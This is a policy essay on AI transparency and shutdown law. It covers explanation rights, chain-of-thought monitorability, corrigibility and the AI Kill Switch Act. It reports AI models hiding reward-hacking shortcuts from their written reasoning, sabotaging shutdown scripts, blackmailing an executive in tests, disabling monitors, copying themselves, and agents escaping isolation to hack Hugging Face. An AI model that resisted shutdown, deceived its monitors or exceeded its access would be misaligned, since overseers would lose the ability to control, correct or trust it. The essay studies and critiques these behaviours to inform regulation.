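The leading European case began when a phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month mobile contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the EU's data protection law (GDPR) by failing to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", according to a press release from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that finding, was unsure what Dun & Bradstreet had to do and asked the CJEU.

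The CJEU answered this in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people would learn nothing from a long formula. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. The applicant with 145 points, for example, could be told that paying off the cards would not have been enough, but that paying them off and staying another two years at the same address would have been. Such an explanation is considerably more useful than the American notice.

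Companies often object that such explanations would reveal trade secrets. According to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the dispute can go to closed proceedings, where the company shows the disputed material to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the customer may see. A company therefore can't refuse outright by calling its scoring method a secret, and the regulator or judge can compare the explanation with the method.

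Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. People can ask for an explanation when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most Annex III uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The organisation that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

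Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR rules don't, because those rules are mainly about decisions with no real human involvement. If a manager reads an AI ranking and then rejects a candidate, the candidate could still ask what part the ranking played. But the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and the article sets no deadline for a reply. The EU has postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2027, so few people are likely to benefit much from Article 86 before then.

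The duty falls on the employer or bank, which may have bought the system and know little about how it works. To address this, the act requires the maker to design high-risk systems so that their users can interpret the output, but how well this works will depend on whether anyone can interpret it.

### Explanations worked out afterwards

A lender that uses a points-based scorecard can take the reasons for a decision from the same arithmetic that produced it. Other lending models combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow by hand, so the lender has to reconstruct the reasons with a second method, which may not show what drove the decision.

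A lender could, for example, build a simple scorecard that imitates its complex model. If the two agree on 95 percent of 100,000 applications, the scorecard reaches a different decision in 5,000 cases, so its reasons can't explain the model's decisions there. In the other 95,000, the two may have reached the same decision for different reasons.

Another approach is to change the inputs one at a time and see how the output changes. This works poorly when factors interact. Suppose a model refuses only people who have both high card balances and a short time at their address. An applicant with both problems could fix either one and be approved. One explanation method might give the two factors equal weight and another might name only one, even if both methods are working correctly. For this model, there is no single correct answer as to which reason was the principal one.

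The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should avoid the problem in high-stakes decisions by using models simple enough to read directly. She pointed out that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would amount to the model itself. Her advice suits lending, where simple models often predict about as well as complex ones, but it doesn't help with the models that now write software and answer medical questions, because nobody has a simple version of those.

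These models can also produce fluent explanations of their decisions, which makes the problem harder to notice. If a loan officer asks a chatbot why it recommended a refusal, it will produce a plausible paragraph. But that paragraph is a new output, not a record of the earlier computation, so a lender that copied it into a notice could not be sure that it gave the real reasons.

### Two things a rule for frontier models could ask for

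A rule for frontier models would also have a different purpose from Regulation B, which helps a person understand one decision. Regulators of frontier AI mostly want to know whether a model is doing what its developer intended, for instance whether it really fixed a program or only made the program appear to work. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines a system's "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

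Most leading models now write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A rule could require developers to keep this text readable and let outsiders see it, or it could require them to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. The chain of thought is far easier to read, but a model may leave things out of it, while activations contain more of what happened but can't be read without special tools.

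The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models comes closest to requiring either. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits companies that sign it to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' chains of thought "if available". The company can't train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission, and it generally can't delay the evaluators from publishing their findings for more than 30 business days. Models considered similarly safe to or safer than an accepted reference model are exempt.

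This is a fairly concrete right of access, but the code doesn't oblige anyone to keep the reasoning readable. It mentions "achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning" only as an example of an emerging safety measure companies might use. A developer whose next model did all its reasoning in activations would have no text to hand over and would still have kept its promise. Companies can also decline to sign the code and show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

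In 2025, a large group of researchers, several of them at the leading AI companies, called written reasoning a valuable but fragile opportunity for oversight (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). They recommended that developers measure how well it can support monitoring, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding how to train and whether to release. The recommendation had no deadline or penalty, but a legislator could turn most of it into a duty if there were an agreed way to measure how well the reasoning supports monitoring.

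### How much the written reasoning leaves out

Several experiments have tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent of the time. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

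A credit notice that left out the real reason three times out of four would be worthless, but these figures are a less serious problem for monitoring. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long and difficult task without working through it in text. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is much better evidence when the task requires it, as many of the most dangerous tasks do. The two models are also nearly two years old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

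Newer models weaken the Google DeepMind argument because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, released only a few months earlier.

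Developers can also make the text less informative by the way they train a model. In October 2026, Google described a case in which this had happened by accident (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A penalty for "reward hacking", in which a model takes shortcuts to earn a high mark in training without really doing the task, had ended up applying to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

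Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

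If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Disclosed shortcuts would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while undisclosed ones rose from 11 to 46. An inspector who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating less than half as much as before, when it was cheating more.

This was one small training run, and Google says it was not part of any production model. But the explanation is more convincing because, in a similar run where the penalty could no longer affect the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

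A rule that a model's reasoning must show no sign of cheating or deception would therefore be a bad one. Developers would have a strong reason to train the signs away, and regulators would lose the evidence while the behaviour continued. California's SB 53 has a milder version of this problem. One of the few near misses that developers must report is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, and a company that can no longer read its model's reasoning will find fewer of these cases to report.

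### Reading activations

If models put less of their reasoning into words, regulators might turn to activations instead. For years, interpretability researchers mainly aimed to reverse-engineer models and explain all their mechanisms. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from this goal to more practical problems. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to catch and investigate misbehaviour in current models, and the worry that reading their outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of it.

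A law requiring developers to fully understand how their models work would therefore demand something that two leading teams in the field no longer treat as their main goal. Such a law might suit people who want to halt frontier AI, but it would be an indirect way to do it, and a legislature that wants a halt should probably state that aim openly.

Researchers are having more success translating activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic describe one tool for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a short description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information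 about the activations.

The tool has already revealed things missing from the written record. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. This matters for safety testing because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

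But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even for making sense to people. Encouragingly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but an informative description can still contain a false detail. A reader also can't tell from a good reconstruction score which sentence to doubt.

The tool also gives regulators incomplete information about causes. It can show, for example, that a model has inferred a user's gender from the context. If a bank used such a model to assess loan applications, the activations might reveal that the model had inferred an applicant's sex, which American lenders may not use against anyone. To know whether the bank had broken the law, an examiner would still have to find out whether the inference affected the decision. The examiner could start by changing the details that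 suggest the applicant's sex and running the application again, which doesn't require reading any activations.

Anthropic builds on tools of this kind to monitor its models in everyday use, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer to report what such tools found, but it shouldn't accept a result that shows no problems as proof that a model is safe.

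### What developers could already do

Neither kind of evidence has an agreed measure. The AI Security Institute writes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. OpenAI can compare two of its own models, but its scores can't be compared with Anthropic's unless both companies use the same tasks and monitor.

Even a shared test would need at least two numbers, the share of misbehavior a monitor catches and its false alarm rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1,000 of 100,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 80 percent of those cases but also raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the rest. The monitor would produce 800 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones. A developer could catch more cases by making the monitor more sensitive, but this would also raise more false alarms. If a law set only a minimum catch rate, a developer could easily meet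 it with a monitor that raised too many false alarms to be usable. Testers also need to know how often the model actually misbehaved, which they can usually know only for situations they have set up themselves.

New tests can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet. A pass mark written into law in 2025 would therefore not have covered it.

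A duty about how developers train models and keep records would be much easier to draft. It could require a developer to state, for each frontier model, whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, and to correct the statement if it later discovered an accident like Google's. It could also require the developer to keep the reasoning from its safety tests for a fixed period and show it to auditors. In Brundage and colleagues' terms for audits, checking the statement would be verification, because an auditor could compare it with the training records without first deciding how faithful the reasoning was.

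The EU code already contains part of such a duty. Signatories must describe the limitations of their safety measures to the Commission's AI Office. One of the code's examples of a limitation is training against bad behaviour in a way that makes later instances harder to spot. Google's episode closely fits this description. Making this a standard question for every model would be a small change.

Requiring developers to keep the reasoning readable would be a bigger step. It could rule out models that reason more efficiently or more capably in activations than in text, and it would tie the law to one technique, which Schuett and colleagues warn against. A developer could also comply by producing readable text that left out whatever mattered. On the other hand, written reasoning is the best view of a model's thinking that outsiders currently have, and it may be hard to get back once competing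 companies have given it up. Lawmakers could start by requiring developers to announce in advance any model whose reasoning is substantially less monitorable than its predecessor's, according to the developer's own tests. The test results would not be comparable between companies, but they would show a decline while there was still time to object.

| Question | US credit notice | European rights to an explanation | Written reasoning under the EU code |
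|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Lenders | Organisations that make automated decisions (GDPR) or use most Annex III systems (Article 86) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, if they sign |
| What triggers the duty? | Refusing credit or taking similar action against a customer | A request from the person affected | Having a model on the market, unless it counts as similarly safe or safer |
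| What must they do, and by when? | Give the principal reasons, or notice of the right to them, generally within 30 days | Explain how they used the person's data, normally within a month (GDPR); explain the AI system's role, with no set deadline (Article 86) | Give evaluators access to the reasoning "if available"; no duty to keep it readable |
| How can an outsider check? | Examiners compare the notice with the lender's records | A regulator or court can examine the method, in private if necessary | Evaluators can read the reasoning but can't tell from the text alone what is missing |
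| What follows a breach? | Damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual suit, and action by regulators | Fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (GDPR); national penalties (Article 86) | No separate penalty for breaking the code; fines for breaching the AI Act itself |
| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes for simple scorecards; only approximately for complex models | The same | Yes for giving access; no agreed measure of whether the reasoning is complete |

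## Corrigibility: the AI Kill Switch Act and the duty to keep a model stoppable

Developers monitor a model's reasoning so that they can step in when something goes wrong. They need a way to stop the model, and it helps if the model doesn't resist. People use the word "corrigible" for both conditions, although a rule about the model's disposition would be very different from a rule about the operator's ability to shut it down. Policymakers who talk about a "kill switch" usually mean the operator's ability.

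### Why a model might resist

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out the problem in a 2015 paper, *Corrigibility*. The system they described would tolerate an off button, repair the button or at least report it if it broke, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, and keep them in control of any new system it built.

Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if somebody switches it off first, and it estimates a 50% chance of being switched off. If it leaves the off button alone, it can expect 5 points. If it loses 1 point for the effort of disabling the button, it can expect 9, so a system that simply maximises its score will disable the button. It would do this even without a fear of death, because it can't finish the task once it is off.

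Rewarding the system for shutdown creates other problems. If shutdown scores 12, the system does best by pressing the button itself, or by alarming its operators into pressing it. If shutdown scores exactly 10, the system has no reason either to block the button or to press it. Soares and colleagues examined a more careful version, called utility indifference. They found that such a system has no reason to keep the button working, and they left the problem open. If the button breaks and repairing it loses 0.1 points, the system scores 10 by leaving it broken and 9.9 by repairing it.

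In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested making the system unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its user. Acting without checking is worth 2 on average, but letting the user switch it off if the plan is bad is worth 5, because the user prevents the −6 outcome. The advantage shrinks if the user makes mistakes, and it disappears once the system is certain of the plan's value to the user.

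Nobody builds today's language models by writing down a score for each outcome, so we can't use this arithmetic to predict how they will behave. It does explain why many researchers don't expect models to be obedient by default, since almost any goal gives a capable system some reason to stay switched on.

### Tests of whether models resist

The best-known experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models involved. In a paper first released in September 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risky AI behaviour, described more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model worked through easy maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the computer down. The model could read and edit that script.

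Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the script and carried on. In the worst case, a model did so 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. Models followed that instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important instructions.

Researchers had already disagreed about the cause of Palisade's earlier results. OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When they told the models plainly that shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer instructions of its own, and most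 models interfered less often, but some still interfered.

In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company where an AI system learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. In a version where Claude had to say whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs it called real and 6.5 percent of those it called a test. These results could mean that the headline rates exaggerate the problem, because the scenario left few other options, or that tests will understate it once models recognise them.

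The rates were much lower when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The model tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5 percent of runs and to copy itself to another server in 2 percent, even though the testers had told it to pursue its goal at all costs.

These results are better evidence that models will push past obstacles to finish a task than evidence of self-preservation. The difference affects the remedy. Clearer instructions would fix a misunderstanding, but a model that has learned in training to finish whatever the obstacle needs different training. The Palisade set-up also let the model edit its own off switch, which no sensible operator would do on purpose.

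### Who asks for the disposition

Some AI developers instruct their models not to resist shutdown. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them not to undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut them down. Claude may object, and may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not resist by lying, sabotage or escape. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its late-2025 versions, forbids models from adopting self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own. The companies use these documents in training, but no outside body enforces them.

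Lawmakers have not gone that far. SB 53 treats a model's evasion of control as a possible catastrophic risk, which large developers must assess and describe. The EU's voluntary code tells developers to consider whether a model harmfully resists changes to its goals. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar, but it is one of the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed.

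A law can specify a shutdown switch much more easily than a disposition to accept shutdown, which would need a test. If a model accepts shutdown in all of 1,000 trials, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. Across a million runs a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 failures daily. A model that recognises the test may also behave differently outside it.

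### California's shrinking duty

California nearly required a kill switch in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started training a model. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and every modified copy that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in detail when it would carry out a shutdown, and to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

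Legislators narrowed the shutdown duty before passing SB 1047. In the July 2024 text (LegiScan, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024), full shutdown could mean stopping "a covered model", with no mention of who was running it. That could have included copies on other people's computers, which a developer cannot switch off. The final bill covered only models that the developer controlled. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. He did not single out the shutdown duty.

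The idea returned in a weaker form in July 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes an amendment that would have made large developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they owned and controlled, but would not have required them to have that ability.

The final law omitted even this disclosure requirement. Its ten framework topics, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists them, include responding to critical safety incidents but not shutdown. In about 13 months, California went from a duty to have a switch, to a proposed duty to say whether one existed, to neither. The disclosure would have told the public little, since any company that hosts its own model can presumably turn it off. Requiring companies to say how long a shutdown takes and when they last tried one would have been more useful.

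### Eleven days in July

The events behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over which California is now suing OpenAI, began two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training research models as agents, with many copies working on separate tasks. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and then to reach the internet through it. After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the store, which also wiped the messages. The team's leaders didn't know that the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

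They were working on a set of 898 hacking puzzles, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on those 198 looked for answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and from 13 July they also worked their way into OpenAI's own network. A security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI later quarantined the main model involved.

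OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent resisting when staff stopped the runs. The company could stop its agents, but for 11 days nobody realised it needed to, even though one team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May. OpenAI had not monitored the agents' written reasoning in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in a separate case, which OpenAI made public in July, the company paused a pre-release model after it escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

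The models' dispositions were unreliable. Some agents refused to join the attack, but another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission, then continued when another agent posted "GO". In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public models could cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold. A company's experimental models may therefore behave much worse than its products.

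OpenAI now requires staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and it is working toward automatic shutdown. It also now rewards models during training for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

### What the Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The sponsors cited the attack, but it can hardly have shaped the wording, because the published text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of 13 July,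 six days before the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at prevailing American cloud prices. If a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second runs at 40 percent of full speed and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is between the EU's threshold and California's. If the rent fell to $1, the same sum would buy 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the bill could stop covering an unchanged model that had been just above the threshold.

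The bill covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others as a hosted or similar service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A giant retailer whose model brought in $300 million would therefore be exempt, whereas SB 53 counts a company's revenue from every source. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then annually.

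Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring companies to maintain the technical ability to stop the system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary must consider, but need not adopt, a graduated scheme in which a company could first slow the model, limit its computing power or disable one capability, and only later suspend it or shut it down. The company might also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. If a model began misusing its access to the web, for example, the company could turn off browsing and leave the rest running. Voluntary standards on how to shut a system down aren't due until 180 days after enactment, three months after the binding rule.

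Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds, and the evidence for them varies a great deal in quality:

| Covered incident | What could show that it happened |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | Records of the instruction and what followed |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | The deaths or losses, and evidence of what the developer or operator intended |
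| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Activity logs for an action; no settled method for an intention |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | A comparison of its conduct with its instructions |

Once the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident has occurred, the government may order a proportionate response, up to full shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed. The government must then verify compliance through audit, inspection or other forensic work.

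The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Ordinary violations carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that defied an emergency order for 30 days could owe $600 million. That would ruin a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but it would be only 1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $60 billion.

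One clause could undo much of this: a "technical defect" that leads to a violation doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters presumably had small faults in mind, but they made no exception for emergency orders, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency could argue that it had 30 days to fix it. The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the switch in advance. An annual drill, with an inspector timing how long the last copy takes to stop, would cost little and reveal most such defects.

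### Would it have covered Hugging Face?

The attack that OpenAI (2026) described would probably not count as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act. An incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects that the bill therefore excludes the events that alarmed lawmakers.

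The government could counter that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a set of 898 puzzles with an automatic grader is structured in any ordinary sense.

The exclusion is sensible because without it, researchers who deliberately provoked a model into resisting shutdown would have to report each time it resisted, and companies might run fewer such tests. The drafters could still protect this testing if they ended the exclusion as soon as a system affected anything outside the test environment.

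### Internal models and downloaded copies

The main model in the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Whether the bill covers that kind of model depends on what "such technology" means. To qualify, a company must offer "such technology" to others and earn its revenue from it, which seems to exclude a model that no customer has used. But a company that qualifies because of its public products must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include any other model it owns that cost enough to develop. The Secretary could settle the question when updating the definitions. SB 1047 avoided this question by applying from before training began, regardless of who later used the model.

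Downloadable models are harder to shut down. If a company publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model, it can turn off its own service but not the thousands of copies that other people may be running. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in 2025 that the developer cannot fully shut down such a model under any circumstances.

SB 1047 limited its shutdown requirement to models "controlled by a developer," but the federal bill has no such wording. If "shut down such technology" means every copy, no covered company could lawfully publish the weights of a covered model. If it means only the company's own copies, the bill leaves out the models that are hardest to stop. The bill requires the Secretary to consider how companies make weights available but doesn't specify what the rule should be. Whether large American companies may release open models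 seems too important to leave to a 90-day rulemaking.

### Proving a hidden intention

Concealment is easiest to prove when a model hides an action. If a model reports to its monitor that it edited one file and the logs show that it edited three, it has hidden something or made a mistake, and investigators can look for a pattern. A hidden capability is harder to prove. If a model scores 30 percent on a hacking test and 80 percent after a little extra training, it may have held back the first time, or the first test may have measured its ability badly.

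The only records of a model's intention are what it writes and what researchers can read from its activations, and both are incomplete. The best evidence would probably come from experiments that test whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. But those are structured tests, so whatever they revealed would not be a covered incident. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding, and a court would review the finding only after the order had taken effect.

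The drafters could delete "intention" without losing much, because a model that acted on a hidden intention by disabling a monitor or changing its safety restrictions without permission would already fall under loss of control.

That definition, by contrast, covers too much because it sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that rewrites a test so that faulty code passes is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. If a company's agents did 100 million tasks a day and one in 100,000 went wrong in this way, the company would have to report 1,000 incidents a day. In theory, the government could also issue an order over each one, although the order would have to be proportionate.

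The bill doesn't require companies to look for incidents. The 15-day reporting period begins when a company becomes aware of one, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. In July 2026, poor monitoring was the main weakness.

### The case against a switch

CyberScoop's article compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a flaw in the access mechanism within a year. The article argues that a kill switch would likewise be a deliberate weakness that attackers could exploit. It concedes that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a switch threatens the availability of a service.

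The comparison to the Clipper Chip is weaker than this concession suggests, because the chip gave the government a way into other people's conversations, while under the Kill Switch Act the company would keep the controls and the government would send it an order. Companies that host models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 under an export-control order. Still, a fast procedure for stopping everything at once would attract hackers and disloyal employees, and someone could forge an order. The bill doesn't say how a company should authenticate an order or protect the mechanism.

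Disruption is the more serious objection. If banks, power companies and water systems come to depend on AI agents, a shutdown could do more damage than the incident that led to it. The bill addresses this with the graduated scheme and an instruction to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, but both appear in the part about writing the rule. The emergency section requires the company to notify users of an order where practicable, but the order itself need only be proportionate to the incident. The section doesn't require the Secretary to consider the disruption to people who rely on the model. Suppose a model serves 200 hospitals and misbehaves at one. Suspending that hospital's account would be proportionate, but if the fault lay in the model itself, the Secretary would have to weigh 199 sudden outages against the chance of a repeat. Requiring the hospitals to keep a fallback would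 help more than anything the bill requires of the developer. According to CyberScoop's article, foreign governments may also avoid American AI if Washington can have it switched off.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when. The first part of this complaint is unfair to this bill, which names the official and the two others to consult. The rest is more justified, because the bill defines lost control vaguely and doesn't address downloaded copies.

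The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* opens with a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it, a scenario the article treats as science fiction. The agents of July 2026 did gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI doesn't report that they took over the machines running the models. This access is a good reason to put the switch somewhere no model has credentials for, such as the power supply, but a requirement to "maintain a technical capability" doesn't ensure that developers will put it there.

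The sponsors made their case before these criticisms appeared, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). They say that no law currently requires developers to keep a working means of intervention, and they cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported one. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. The comparison is a fair reply to those who fear for American leadership in AI, but it doesn't address what a hospital should do during an outage.

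Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. This is stricter than the description given by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who praises the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill is looser in another respect, because three of the four kinds of incident need not have harmed anyone.

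Congress has not passed the bill. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy, a Republican, was preparing his own kill switch bill and that the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of its main AI bills. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers before newly elected members take their seats in January.

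| Question | SB 1047's shutdown duty (vetoed) | AI Kill Switch Act (introduced) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Companies that offer a system developed with over $100 million of compute and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| What triggers the duty? | Starting to train the model | Meeting both thresholds; for orders, a covered incident outside testing |
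| What must they do, and by when? | Be able to stop training and all copies they control, before training begins | Be able to stop, restrict and shut down the system, under a rule due 90 days after enactment; report incidents within 15 days; obey orders as soon as practicable |
| How can an outsider check? | Yearly outside audit; the attorney general can read the full safety protocol | The government verifies compliance after an order; no required drill, and companies' non-public submissions stay confidential |
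| What follows a breach? | Court orders; if harm or an imminent threat results, up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for repeat offences | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency provisions, with 30 days to correct technical defects |
| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes for copies the developer controls | Yes for hosted models; no for downloaded copies or for proving a hidden intention |

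## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Even without a kill switch law, the US government has already forced a company to switch off frontier models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting exports of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both worldwide that evening. The AI Kill Switch Act, which reached Congress six weeks later, at least lists the incidents that would justify an order and lets companies appeal.

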